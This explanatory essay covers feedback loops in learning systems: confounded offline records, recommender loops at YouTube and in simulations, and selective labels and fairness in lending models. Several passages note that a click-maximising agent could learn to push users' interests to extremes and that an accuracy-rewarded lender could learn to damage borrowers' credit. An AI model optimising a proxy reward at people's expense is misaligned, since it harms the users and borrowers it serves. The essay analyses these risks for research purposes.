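Suppose a loan officer interviews 1,000 applicants who look identical on paper. Half have steady jobs, which the officer learns in conversation but doesn't record. The officer gives large loans to 80% of those with steady jobs and 20% of the others, and small loans to the rest. The size of the loan has no effect on repayment.

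| | Repaid a large loan | Repaid a small loan |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| No steady job | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| **All that the records show** | **410 of 500 (82%)** | **290 of 500 (58%)** |

An agent that learns from the bottom row will conclude that large loans make people more likely to repay. If it gives everyone a large loan, it will predict that 82% will repay, but only 70% will. Conservatism doesn't prevent this error, because the records contain 500 loans of each size, so neither estimate looks uncertain. Weighting doesn't prevent it either, because every applicant appears in the records to have had a 50% chance of a large loan. Each large loan therefore gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is still 82%.

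Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) stress in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* that no sample size is large enough to solve the problem of unmeasured confounding. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) points out that no one can check for it from the records alone. In the car-loan study, the researchers could not find out how the lender had set its prices, so they could not rule it out.

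Prejudice is sometimes an unmeasured confounder. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of race, which can affect a patient's access to treatment but is usually missing from patient records. If Black patients receive a treatment less often and also recover less often, because their other care is worse, the treatment will look more effective than it is. If a loan officer dislikes a group whose members repay as well as anyone else, however, that dislike affects who gets which loan but isn't linked to repayment, so it doesn't distort the comparison between loans. It does leave few records of large loans to that group, so a conservative agent will give such loans a lower estimated value.

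Hess and colleagues replace the single misleading estimate with a range. Their method needs an assumption, called Γ, about how far unrecorded reasons could have changed the odds of each decision. In the loan example, the odds of a large loan were 1 to 1 in the records but really 4 to 1 for people with steady jobs and 1 to 4 for the others, so a Γ of 4 is enough. The records are then compatible with a repayment rate between 55% and 89% if everyone gets a large loan, and between 36% and 74% if everyone gets a small one. Because these ranges overlap, they don't establish that large loans are better. But someone has to choose Γ, usually from knowledge of the field, and a value that is too low makes the result look more certain than it is.

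An agent that can still experiment can do better by combining the records with its own trials. Juliani and colleagues hid the angle of one joint from a simulated hopping robot, though the agent that produced the records had seen it. The robot achieved less than half of its normal performance, and learning from the records with standard methods, including CQL, didn't solve the problem. Juliani and colleagues instead used the records to calculate an upper limit on how good each situation could be, and used that limit to guide the robot's own trials. This worked better than the standard methods in a series of simulated tasks.

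Recording the logging policy's probabilities can also prevent the problem. If the loan officer had noted an 80% or 20% chance of a large loan beside each decision, the weights would be 1.25 and 5. The estimate would then be (360 × 1.25 + 50 × 5) / 1,000 = 70%, which is correct even though the records still don't mention jobs. Few people could state such a probability for their own decisions, but software that chooses partly at random can save the exact probability with every decision.

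## Do recommender systems reinforce their own past choices?

A recommender learns mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders showed people. If those recommenders rarely showed an item, the next one has little evidence about it and may rarely show it too. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) notes that these logs usually record only positive signs of interest, such as a view or a purchase. A missing entry may mean that someone disliked an item or that they never saw it.

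Facebook's Horizon platform, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, runs the full cycle with reinforcement learning. Its agent decides whether to send someone a notification or drop it.

1. The current policy makes its decisions. For each one, the system records the policy's probability of making it and what the person did afterwards.
2. Software joins the records into a sequence for each person and calculates the rewards, which count activity and interactions and subtract a penalty for sending.
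3. A new policy learns from these records offline, and engineers use the recorded probabilities to estimate how well it would do.
4. If the estimate looks good, the engineers release the policy to some users. It keeps exploring a little and trains again every day on the results of its own decisions.

In live tests, the new policy initially performed as well as the supervised system it replaced, then improved as it collected its own data. The cycle can therefore correct mistakes, because a policy that sends useless notifications soon receives low rewards for them. But when the policy drops a useful notification, it gets no such evidence of its mistake.

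Most recommenders don't use reinforcement learning. Castells and Jannach describe modern ones as mainly supervised models, trained to predict people's choices. Both kinds of system reinforce their past choices when they are retrained on people's responses to their recommendations. An agent that maximises reward over time can also increase its reward by changing what people want.

### Popularity, range and similarity

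People often use "filter bubble" for three effects. Popular items can become more popular because the system shows them more, one user's range can narrow, and different users' choices can become more similar. The last two can occur separately, as in two invented cases where four people use a music service. In the first, each person listens to a different genre until the service's recommendations lead everyone to spend half their time on pop. In the second, all four listen equally to the same four genres, and then each settles on a different one.

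| | Genres per listener | Share of the top genre | Overlap between two listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds pop | 1 → 2 | 25% → 50% | 0 → 1/3 |
| Everyone specialises | 4 → 1 | 25% → 25% | 1 → 0 |

Overlap here is the *Jaccard index*, the number of genres both people play divided by the number at least one of them plays. In the first case, each person's range grows, while demand concentrates and people become more alike. In the second, each person's range shrinks, total demand stays the same and people have less in common. Measuring only one of these effects can therefore give a misleading picture of the other two.

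### Degenerate feedback loops

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied how a user's tastes might change in response to recommendations. In their simulation, a user has a level of interest μ in each item, and clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). That is 50% when μ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 27% when it is −1. A click raises the interest by a small step δ, and passing over the item lowers it by the same amount. The average change each time the item appears is therefore

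δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1)

This is +0.46δ at an interest of 1 and −0.46δ at −1, so when δ is positive, mild likes and dislikes both tend to get stronger. Some items have a negative δ, so clicking on them makes the user less interested, as with a song that people tire of.

Jiang and colleagues call interests *degenerate* if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Writing μ₀ for the starting interests and μₜ for those at time t, they define two versions:

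- weak degeneracy: the distance between μₜ and μ₀ keeps reaching new highs without limit, though it may shrink in between
- strong degeneracy: the distance goes to infinity and stays large

In this model, an extreme interest value means that the chance of a click is close to 0 or 1.

They proved that if the system keeps showing an item forever, weak degeneracy occurs under mild conditions. Above some threshold, the user's interest in the item must always have some chance of rising further, and below it, some chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change in interest has a maximum size and that extreme interests keep becoming more extreme on average.

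Not every user meets these conditions. In a simpler version of the model without randomness, each showing multiplies the user's interest in an item by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and to 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 after ten and keeps shrinking toward zero. Whether repetition makes interest grow without limit depends on the user's psychology, although the recommender controls how often it shows the item.

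A more accurate recommender can make a user's interests drift faster. If it has exact data on those interests and always shows the five items that interest the user most, the user is likely to click on them, which raises interests that were already high. A less accurate recommender sometimes shows items that the user ignores. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders on 100 items over 5,000 steps. Those given the user's interests, or how fast they would grow, caused faster drift than Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule, which had to learn from clicks. The random recommender caused the slowest drift, and all the others soon concentrated on about five items.

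Drift was fastest when the recommender picked the items with the largest δ, a strategy that also gets the most clicks in the long run. An agent with clicks as its proxy reward could therefore learn to push people's interests to extremes. A recommender that maximises only the next click would not favour an item because its appeal will grow.

Steady random exploration spreads recommendations over more items, so each interest changes more slowly. But a small amount of noise sped up this drift for the recommender that had exact information about the user's interests. That recommender tended to stay with the items the user liked best at the start, and a little noise led it to other items whose appeal grew faster. Drift slowed only as the noise increased further, and even entirely random recommendations didn't stop it while the pool of items stayed fixed.

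A growing pool of items can stop the drift. A service that runs forever with a fixed number of items must show at least one of them infinitely often, but steadily adding items lets it limit how often each appears. For example, a service that shows five items at a time, and each item at most ten times, needs one new item every two steps. In the simulations, random choice and the upper-confidence-bound rule largely stopped the drift even when the pool grew more slowly than such a limit requires, while Thompson sampling needed steady growth. New items didn't help the recommenders with exact knowledge, because they kept returning to the same items.

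The learning algorithms in this study are simple forms of reinforcement learning, but the study models only one hypothetical user, so it can't show whether people become more alike. Engineers also can't easily check the model against real people, because they can observe what people click on but not what interests them.

### Correcting the loop at YouTube

YouTube ran one of the few live tests of reinforcement learning against this problem. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to choose among millions of videos based on what a user had watched. Its reward reflected clicks, viewing and other activity over the following four to ten hours. The agent was one of many systems that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations before users saw them.

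The agent learned from the logs of earlier recommenders. Without a correction, such an agent chooses each video in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the logs, as in the ten-item simulation above. Once engineers release the agent, its choices go into the next set of logs, and the next version multiplies those frequencies by reward again. Suppose video A gets 60% of the showings and video B gets 40%. If both earn the same reward, the split stays at 60–40 in every later version. If A earns 10% more reward, its share reaches about 80% after ten versions. If B earns 10% more, it overtakes A after five versions, or after 49 if it starts with only 1% of the showings.

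Chen and colleagues corrected for this with importance weighting, which requires the logging policy's probabilities. But they didn't control all the systems that had produced the logs, and some involved no randomness. So they trained a second output of the agent's network to predict what the old mixture of recommenders would choose for a given user.

They accepted two inaccuracies to keep training stable. The weight accounts only for the choice of the current video and ignores the different viewing histories that the new policy would produce later. They also capped the weight at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, or about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that without a tight cap, the policy may learn too much from a few rare videos that happened to do well.

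Another problem is that YouTube recommends several videos at once, while the weighted agent tends to put nearly all its probability on the best one. In a simulation with two videos worth 10 and 9 and eight worth 1, it almost ignored the second-best. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each training update by

K(1 − π)^(K − 1)

where π is the agent's current probability of picking the video and K is the number of picks, which they set at 16. The multiplier is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, but only 0.56 for one at 20%. Sixteen picks would already include the second video 97% of the time, so the agent gains little by making it more likely and can give other videos a chance.

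| Change tested on YouTube | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Train partly on randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Weight the logs | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjust for several recommendations at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The engineers made these changes one after another, so the gains were not all measured against the original system. The first gain came from randomising recommendations for only 5% of users. The engineers sampled these recommendations from the agent's likely choices, because completely random videos could have been inappropriate.

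Weighting nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the top ranks, which is the most direct evidence about the loop. The previous version had evidently nominated some videos mainly because its predecessors did. Watch time didn't change significantly, so the less popular nominations did little apparent harm. But the ranking model could still have filtered out many of them. According to the economics survey, the YouTube study gives no figures for the diversity of recommendations, so the effect on what people saw remains unknown.

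### Newer corrections and live tests

YouTube's weight covers only one recommendation, although the reward comes from hours of later activity. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* tests a weight that multiplies the ratios for up to ten recommendations in a row. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose a song and three times as likely to choose the next, the combined ratio is 6, while the ratio for the first song alone is 2. On a public dataset of five billion music interactions, the estimated reward per session was 0.631 with ten ratios, 0.625 with one and 0.613 with no correction.

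The gain from extra steps is small and was measured only offline. The best-performing version also capped weights at 0.5. With a single ratio, a song that both policies choose equally often would have a weight of 1, and one that the new policy chooses 100 times as often would have a weight of 100, but the cap reduces both to 0.5. The method can reduce the influence of songs that the new policy chooses much less often, but it gives neglected songs no more influence than ordinary ones. It may therefore raise the estimated reward without doing much about popularity bias.

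*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours outputs scoring above their group's average. Its engineers restricted training updates to cases where they judged the learning signal reliable. In an eight-day live test, its users saw and clicked on items from more categories than users of the production system did. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to narrow what a service offers, though eight days is a short time for a feedback loop to build up.

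Designers can also choose a reward that works against the loop, helping new items rather than ones that are already popular. New items have little history, so a ranking based on predicted clicks can easily pass them over. The economics survey describes an agent on the Chinese shopping site Taobao that estimates the value of new items over the early part of their lives. In a one-week live test in 2021, using the agent's scores raised page views of new items by 8.67% and the value of their sales by 18.03%, compared with the click-based ranking.

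### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Live tests rarely run long enough to follow all three effects over many cycles. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates two years of shopping, starting from the real purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. None of its recommenders uses reinforcement learning. All except a simple popularity ranking learn from past purchases, and the researchers updated them every simulated month.

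Each time a simulated customer buys something, there is a fixed chance, called the adoption rate, that the choice comes from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise, the customer chooses from a mixture of popular items, past purchases and unfamiliar items. The researchers measured variety with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. The two recommenders with the most different results were LightGCN and NeuMF. These are the changes as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%:

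| Recommender | Gini of individual purchases | Gini of total demand | Overlap between customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | −11% | +28% | +110% |
| NeuMF | −35% | about the same | −33% |

LightGCN and most of the other recommenders made each customer's purchases more even but concentrated overall demand on fewer items. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, so customers spread their purchases more evenly across the same items. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the test, made customers' purchases less alike. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how much a recommender concentrates demand, although it can speed up changes in taste in the model by Jiang and colleagues.

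A lower Gini coefficient for an individual means that their purchases are more even, but doesn't show that they have discovered anything new. Someone who buys coffee and pens ten times each has a coefficient of 0, while someone who buys coffee 17 times and three other items once each has a coefficient of 0.6, despite buying twice as many different things.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. With one of them, SpectralCF, Last.fm users spread their plays more evenly, but the most popular music gained almost no new listeners. Users were mostly shifting their plays among music they already listened to.

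On Amazon, SpectralCF strongly concentrated demand. The Gini coefficient of total purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. In one example, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. Demand concentration changed much less on Last.fm, partly because its users' tastes overlapped less to begin with.

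The 2026 study also followed each simulation month by month. In any given month, individual consumption was more even at higher adoption rates, but at every rate it became less even over the months. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is an illusion created by comparing only the final results.

The decline doesn't show that recommendations cause narrowing, however, because simulated users with an adoption rate of zero, who ignored every recommendation, also narrowed their consumption. When users chose for themselves, 40% of the options came from their own history and another 40% from popular items, so the simulation built in repetition and imitation. Comparing adoption rates gives better evidence about the recommenders, and indicates that they spread each user's consumption more evenly while often concentrating total demand.

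### Evidence from real platforms

A field experiment supports that combination. Barlacchi and colleagues report that Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar (2018) tested recommendations on a real shopping site and found that they made individual customers' purchases more varied but purchases across all customers less varied. The recommendations used *collaborative filtering*, which draws on the choices of similar customers. The experiment is stronger evidence than the simulation because its customers followed their own habits instead of a researcher's formula.

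Studies of music suggest the opposite for individuals. In their review of earlier work, Barlacchi and colleagues cite two Spotify studies, a field experiment by David Holtz and colleagues (2020) and a study by Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020), as evidence that recommendations reduce the variety of what people listen to. The difference may partly come from the products, since a shopper who has a kettle has little use for another, while a listener can keep playing similar songs.

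Evidence on news and politics is also divided. The same review cites a YouTube audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), which found that chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. It also cites work by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. These findings are compatible because an audit of links can show where recommendations lead without showing how many people follow them, and people's viewing can change before their opinions do.

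Some of the narrowing comes from users themselves. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, which found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. They also cite a 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens by Tien Nguyen and colleagues, which found that both the films recommended to users and the films they chose became less varied over time. Such a decline could come from the recommender, a natural narrowing of taste, or both. A study can't fully separate these causes by crediting every click to the user, because earlier recommendations may have shaped what the user wants to click on.

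These studies cover commercial recommenders in general, most of which are supervised models. The studies are therefore good evidence that feedback loops can affect real people, but weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning makes the effects larger or smaller.

Even randomised experiments can miss part of the loop if the versions being compared share training data. When YouTube tested weighting, nearly all the training data came from users of the old version, so the new version had little chance to learn from its own choices. The earlier test of randomised recommendations came closer to separating the loops. It gave the exploring and non-exploring versions 5% of users each, and neither trained on the other's data. But both also trained on data from the remaining 90% of users, who received ordinary recommendations, so the two versions still shared most of their training data.

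## What happens when a lender learns only from the loans it makes?

A lender can find out whether someone repays only by lending them money, so its records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. A recommender, by contrast, can show a video it previously ignored with little risk. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the term *selective labels* for outcomes that a decision-maker observes only after a positive decision. Employers also face this problem, because they don't see how the candidates they turn down would have performed.

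Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, treat lending as a contextual bandit with two actions:

1. An applicant arrives, and the lender sees some features, such as income.
2. If the lender approves the loan, it receives +1 for repayment or −1 for default, and adds the outcome to its data.
3. If it refuses, it receives 0 and learns nothing.

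With these rewards, the lender should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Real lenders have to be stricter, because a default costs more than a repaid loan earns. A lender that earns 20 cents on each dollar repaid and loses 80 cents on each dollar in default breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay.

### How a wrong belief survives

Suppose 90% of people in group B would repay such a loan, but only six of the first ten borrowers did. The lender estimates the group's repayment rate at 60% and refuses everyone in it. Refusals add no data, so the lender may turn away thousands of good customers without changing its estimate. This is the hot stove effect again, and Pacchiano and colleagues call such false rejections self-fulfilling. The lender can correct false approvals because it sees the defaults.

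To discover its mistake about group B, the lender has to make loans that look unprofitable. If it makes 20 trial loans of one dollar and 18 borrowers repay, the group's record rises from 6 out of 10 to 24 out of 30, which is exactly the break-even rate. After that, one more repayment is enough for the lender to start approving group B on the evidence. The lender doesn't know in advance which of these cases it is in:

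| True repayment rate | Expected defaults in 20 trial loans | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | +$2 |
| 60% | 8 | −$4 |

If the low estimate was right, the experiment costs $4 once. If the estimate was wrong, a lender that never experiments gives up ten cents on every future applicant from group B, and those applicants go without loans they would have repaid.

### Exploring without lending to everyone

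The simplest way to explore is to approve some applicants at random, but this produces many defaults. The upper-confidence-bound rule explores more selectively by favouring cases the agent knows little about. Pacchiano and colleagues developed another selective method, PLOT, for neural networks. When the current network would refuse an applicant, PLOT sometimes adds that person to the data as if they had repaid, retrains the network and checks whether it now predicts repayment. If so, the lender approves the loan.

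The invented repayment has a large effect when the data contain few borrowers like the applicant. If the applicant resembles 50 past borrowers who defaulted, one invented repayment changes little and the refusal stands. The method therefore explores less as real outcomes accumulate. In tests, PLOT was three to five times as likely to reverse a mistaken refusal as a correct one.

Pacchiano and colleagues ran those tests on census records, a bank's marketing results and pictures of handwritten digits, not on loans. In the census records, a person earning over $50,000 counted as a good borrower. They hid the answer for every case the algorithm refused. PLOT matched or beat the other methods, including one that never explored. The researchers assumed that the chance of repayment for a given kind of applicant never changes and that outcomes arrive immediately, whereas a real lender may wait years.

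Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, found that PLOT's optimism can lead to too many bad approvals, especially early on. They tried a second network that learns to represent people in a way that hides whether they come from the lender's past customers or from the new applicants. This makes the network less dependent on peculiarities of the people whom the lender happened to approve before. On the census data, the average results for every 100 people, 24 of whom were good borrowers, were roughly as follows:

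| | Approved | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on past approvals | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Second network | 66 | 20 | 46 |

The second network accepts six more good borrowers but also 42 more bad ones, so no lender could use it alone. Gal and colleagues instead used it to choose which refused applicants to reconsider, and PLOT then made the decision. This combination made fewer costly mistakes than PLOT alone on all four of their datasets, two of which contained real credit records, from home-equity loans and credit cards. But records of default exist only for people who once got credit, so even these tests leave out the people whom every lender had turned away.

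Gal and colleagues also compared White people with everyone else in the census data. The second network approved similar shares of good borrowers in both groups, and similar shares of bad ones, while the leading methods treated the groups quite differently. Adding the network to PLOT narrowed PLOT's gap between the groups. Nobody had instructed the network to equalise the groups, though the number of people it approved may explain part of the effect.

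Lee and colleagues pointed out that repayment predictions are often uncertain for people from groups that banks used to exclude. One remedy they describe is to approve an applicant if the top of the likely range for their repayment chance exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 83%, a lender would refuse a well-documented applicant at 80%, give or take 2 points, but approve a less familiar applicant at 78%, give or take 8. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because it responds to uncertainty rather than group membership.

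They compared several kinds of exploration over ten simulated quarters and found little difference between them. A method that also counts the outcomes of refused loans did better. It uses the model's own predictions for those outcomes, since they are unknown. When past discrimination or faulty measurement had distorted the repayment data, this method reduced the disparities with little or no loss of profit. When the data were undistorted, it earned somewhat less than the others. The training formula rewards the model for predicting that refused applicants would have repaid, so the method may work partly as another form of optimism.

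### When exploration pays

In *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting*, Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues (2024) compared lenders that explore with a *greedy* lender, which always approves the applicants who look best on current evidence. They consider the greedy lender a fair description of ordinary credit scoring, in which a lender updates its model with the results of its own loans.

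Each simulated round has 100 applicants from up to four groups. About 27% of applicants would default, so a lender that approved people at random would lose about seven cents per dollar. The features that predict default differ between groups, and the lender learns nothing about one group from lending to another. One exploring agent uses Thompson sampling. The other uses *information-directed sampling*, which weighs the profit the lender expects to give up on a loan against how much it would learn from the outcome.

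In one version, the same 100 people apply in every round and the lender approves one. In the other, 100 new people apply each round and the lender approves ten.

| Groups | Lender's model | Applicants | Result, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | adequate | same every round | both exploring agents beat greedy |
| One | adequate | new every round | greedy beat both exploring agents |
| Four | adequate | same every round | information-directed, Thompson, greedy |
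| Four | adequate | new every round | information-directed, Thompson, greedy |
| Four | too simple | same every round | information-directed, greedy, Thompson |
| Four | too simple | new every round | greedy beat both exploring agents |

When there is only one group and new applicants arrive every round, the greedy lender sees enough variety without deliberately exploring. With four groups, new applicants are no longer enough, because the greedy lender settles early on a group that looks good and learns little about the others. It also spread its loans less evenly across the groups than the exploring lenders did. Some of that concentration may have been justified, since the groups' default rates were equal only on average over 50 simulations and could differ in any one of them.

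In the last two rows, a neural network generated the defaults, but the lenders used a much simpler formula that could not represent the pattern, and they all lost money. This limits the case for exploration, because extra data don't help much if the model can't learn from them. A lender could harm its customers by experimenting and gain almost nothing.

### Disparities that the lender's records hide

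Selective labels make unfairness hard to measure as well as hard to correct. Equal opportunity, for example, compares groups by the approval rate among people who would repay. In the earlier example of two loan policies, Policy 2 approved 70% of good payers in group A (56 of 80) and 90% in group B (45 of 50). But the lender can identify good payers only among the people it approved, so in its own data the approval rate for good payers is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that the gap measured this way is always zero, however large the true gap is.

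The lender could use a model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the predictions can create a false gap between groups. Suppose two groups repay at the same rate, the lender refuses 40% of group A and 80% of group B, and the model underestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups. The estimated repayment rate is then 4 points too low for group A as a whole (40% × 10) and 8 points too low for group B (80% × 10), so group B's rate appears to be 4 points lower than group A's.

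Valdrighi and colleagues built an agent, SELLF, that penalises the estimated gap and also avoids policies that make refused applicants very different from approved ones. It therefore approves some riskier applicants, whose outcomes improve the estimates. They tested it in a simulation based on American credit scores. A person's score rises one step after repayment and falls one step after default, and each lender starts with a balance of 1,000.

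| Agent | True gap in equal opportunity | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Penalises the gap seen among approved people | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| Penalises the true gap, which no real lender could see | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The second agent was trained to be fair and behaved almost exactly like the first, because the gap it was trained to reduce was always zero. SELLF nearly closed the true gap, but measured from the starting balance, it earned about 40% as much as the agent trained only to maximize profit. A version that refused the least promising applicants outright earned about half as much, with a gap of 0.05. In a second simulation, of school admissions, neither SELLF nor any of the methods compared with it reduced the gap to the target of 0.05.

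### Loans that hurt the borrower

So far, the cost of a bad loan has fallen on the lender. A default also damages the borrower's credit record. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used a one-step model to ask whether fairness rules leave a disadvantaged group better off after the loans have been repaid or not. For a borrower with a chance ρ of repaying,

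expected score change = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain in credit score after repayment and c₋ is the (negative) change after default. With +75 points for repayment and −150 for default, this becomes 225ρ − 150. A loan therefore raises the borrower's score on average only if ρ is above 2/3. At 90%, the expected change is +52.5 points, and at 40% it is −60.

A lender usually needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does to benefit from a loan. If the lender gains $1 from a repaid loan and loses $5 on a default, it breaks even at a repayment chance of 5/6, or 83%. People with a repayment chance between 67% and 83% would benefit from a loan that the lender has no immediate reason to make. Below 67%, the loan is bad for both the borrower and the lender.

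Take an invented disadvantaged group of 100 people:

| People | Chance of repaying | Lender's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +$0.40 | +52.5 |
| 30 | 70% | −$0.80 | +7.5 |
| 50 | 40% | −$2.60 | −60 |

A lender that maximises profit approves the first 20, and the average score in the whole group rises by 10.5 points. If it approved the next 30 as well, the rise would be 12.75 points, the best possible result. Every loan beyond those 50 reduces the gain, which is only 6.75 points with 60 approvals. With 80, the average falls by 5.25 points.

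Suppose the lender must satisfy demographic parity, which means approving the same share of both groups. If the advantaged group is much larger and the lender's best approval rate there is 80%, it will probably keep a rate near 80% and apply it to the disadvantaged group too. The disadvantaged group then gets more loans, but its credit scores fall. Liu and colleagues call this *active harm*. They use *relative harm* for a result worse than under profit maximisation, even if scores still rise, as with 60 approvals.

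They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the groups' scores and the lender's costs. In some cases, demographic parity lowers the average while equal opportunity does not. Profit maximisation never lowers it if the chance of repayment at which the lender breaks even is at least as high as the chance at which a borrower's expected score stays the same. The fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the lender has been underestimating the disadvantaged group's chances of repaying, because the extra borrowers are then safer than they look.

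The choice of rule therefore depends on how historical bias lowered a group's scores. If the low scores come from a mistaken belief, lending more to the group corrects the mistake and helps the borrowers. If past discrimination has made its members poorer and actually less likely to repay, the same loans may harm them. Exploration carries the same risk. If group B's true repayment rate were 60%, the 20 trial borrowers would lose 15 points on average, and the eight who defaulted would lose 150 points each.

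Liu and colleagues suggest raising the group's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. In the example, that would mean approving 50 people. But the lender needs to know how loans affect scores. Their model also assumes that a refusal has no effect, when in practice it can also leave people worse off if it prevents them from training for a job or sends them to other lenders.

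### Repeating the decision

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated decision rules over many steps to study their long-term fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues summarise the finding that meeting a fairness requirement in each round doesn't guarantee fairness in the long run, because the population reacts to the decisions.

In one invented example, a lender approves the same share of good payers in both groups each time, but defaults after the first round leave fewer good payers in group B.

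| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved, round 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Good payers approved, round 2 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| **Both rounds** | **290 of 400 (72.5%)** | **90 of 150 (60%)** |

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that could produce such a change. To satisfy demographic parity, a bank approves more people from a group with lower credit scores. More of them default, which lowers the group's average score. Applicants the bank refuses apply elsewhere, and the resulting credit checks lower their scores too. The gap between the groups then grows, even though the bank initially met its target.

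How fast this happens depends on facts a developer may not know, such as how many points a borrower loses by defaulting. She and colleagues therefore run the loop many times with different assumptions and look for the ones that affect fairness most. They want to find out which design choices and outside conditions deserve attention before a system goes into use, not to predict what will happen to a particular bank.

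### When a fairer policy also earns more

Lending to people just below the cut-off can also benefit the lender later. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine lenders that choose how much weight to give fairness, from 0 for profit alone to 1 for fairness alone. On past data, more fairness never raises profit. They ask whether this still holds after the decisions change people's scores.

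An applicant at the lender's break-even point has an 83% chance of repaying, so the first loan brings no expected profit. If they repay, their score rises. Suppose their chance of repaying the next loan is then 90%, which gives that loan an expected profit of $0.40. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Since the first loan is repaid 83% of the time, approving it adds about $0.33 to expected future profit, while refusing it adds nothing. The lender should therefore approve people slightly below its usual cut-off even if it doesn't care about fairness, as long as repaying one loan makes people more likely to repay the next.

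Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from American credit data published in 2007. The population on which the simulation was based was 88% White and 12% Black. A default meant a loss of 150 points, and a refusal meant a loss of 50. "Fairer" meant a lower refusal rate for the group that the lender refused most, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The lender maximised its profit from Black applicants by setting their cut-off at a score of about 655.

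| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that were worse for both sides | Cut-off for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | about 550 |

A lender that ignored fairness would thus have had lower losses and refused fewer Black applicants under a fairer policy. The cut-off for white applicants hardly changed.

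The result depends on the definition of fairness. When the goal was equal refusal rates for the two groups, the lender could also meet it by refusing more white applicants. The cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to about 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. Because the large majority of applicants were white, the lender lost more profit on them than it gained from Black applicants, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

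The lender's measure of success also matters. In an extreme test, repayment didn't raise credit scores but default still lowered them, so approving more Black applicants made the group less creditworthy on average. A lender that measured success by profit did not gain from this, but one that measured it by correct decisions appeared to improve, because people who had defaulted became easier to refuse correctly. An agent rewarded for accuracy could therefore learn to damage borrowers' credit because doing so increases its reward.

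The study covers only one round of changes, and a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily leave borrowers better off. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, a borrower with a 67% to 83% chance of repaying gains from a loan on average. A loan to someone with a lower chance may count as a fairness success but leave them with a worse credit score.

### Experimenting on real applicants

None of these studies affected who received a loan. Pacchiano and colleagues and Gal and colleagues replayed existing data, Kiatsupaibul and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used simulated applicants, and Valdrighi and colleagues combined real credit statistics with assumed rules for how scores change. The simulations show that the mechanisms are possible and under what conditions they appear, but not how often real lenders make self-fulfilling refusals or how large the effects are.

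None of the studies names a lender that uses reinforcement learning to approve or refuse applicants. But if Kiatsupaibul and colleagues are right that ordinary credit scoring resembles a greedy agent, lenders can have the problem of selective labels without using reinforcement learning, and they lack the exploration that might correct it.

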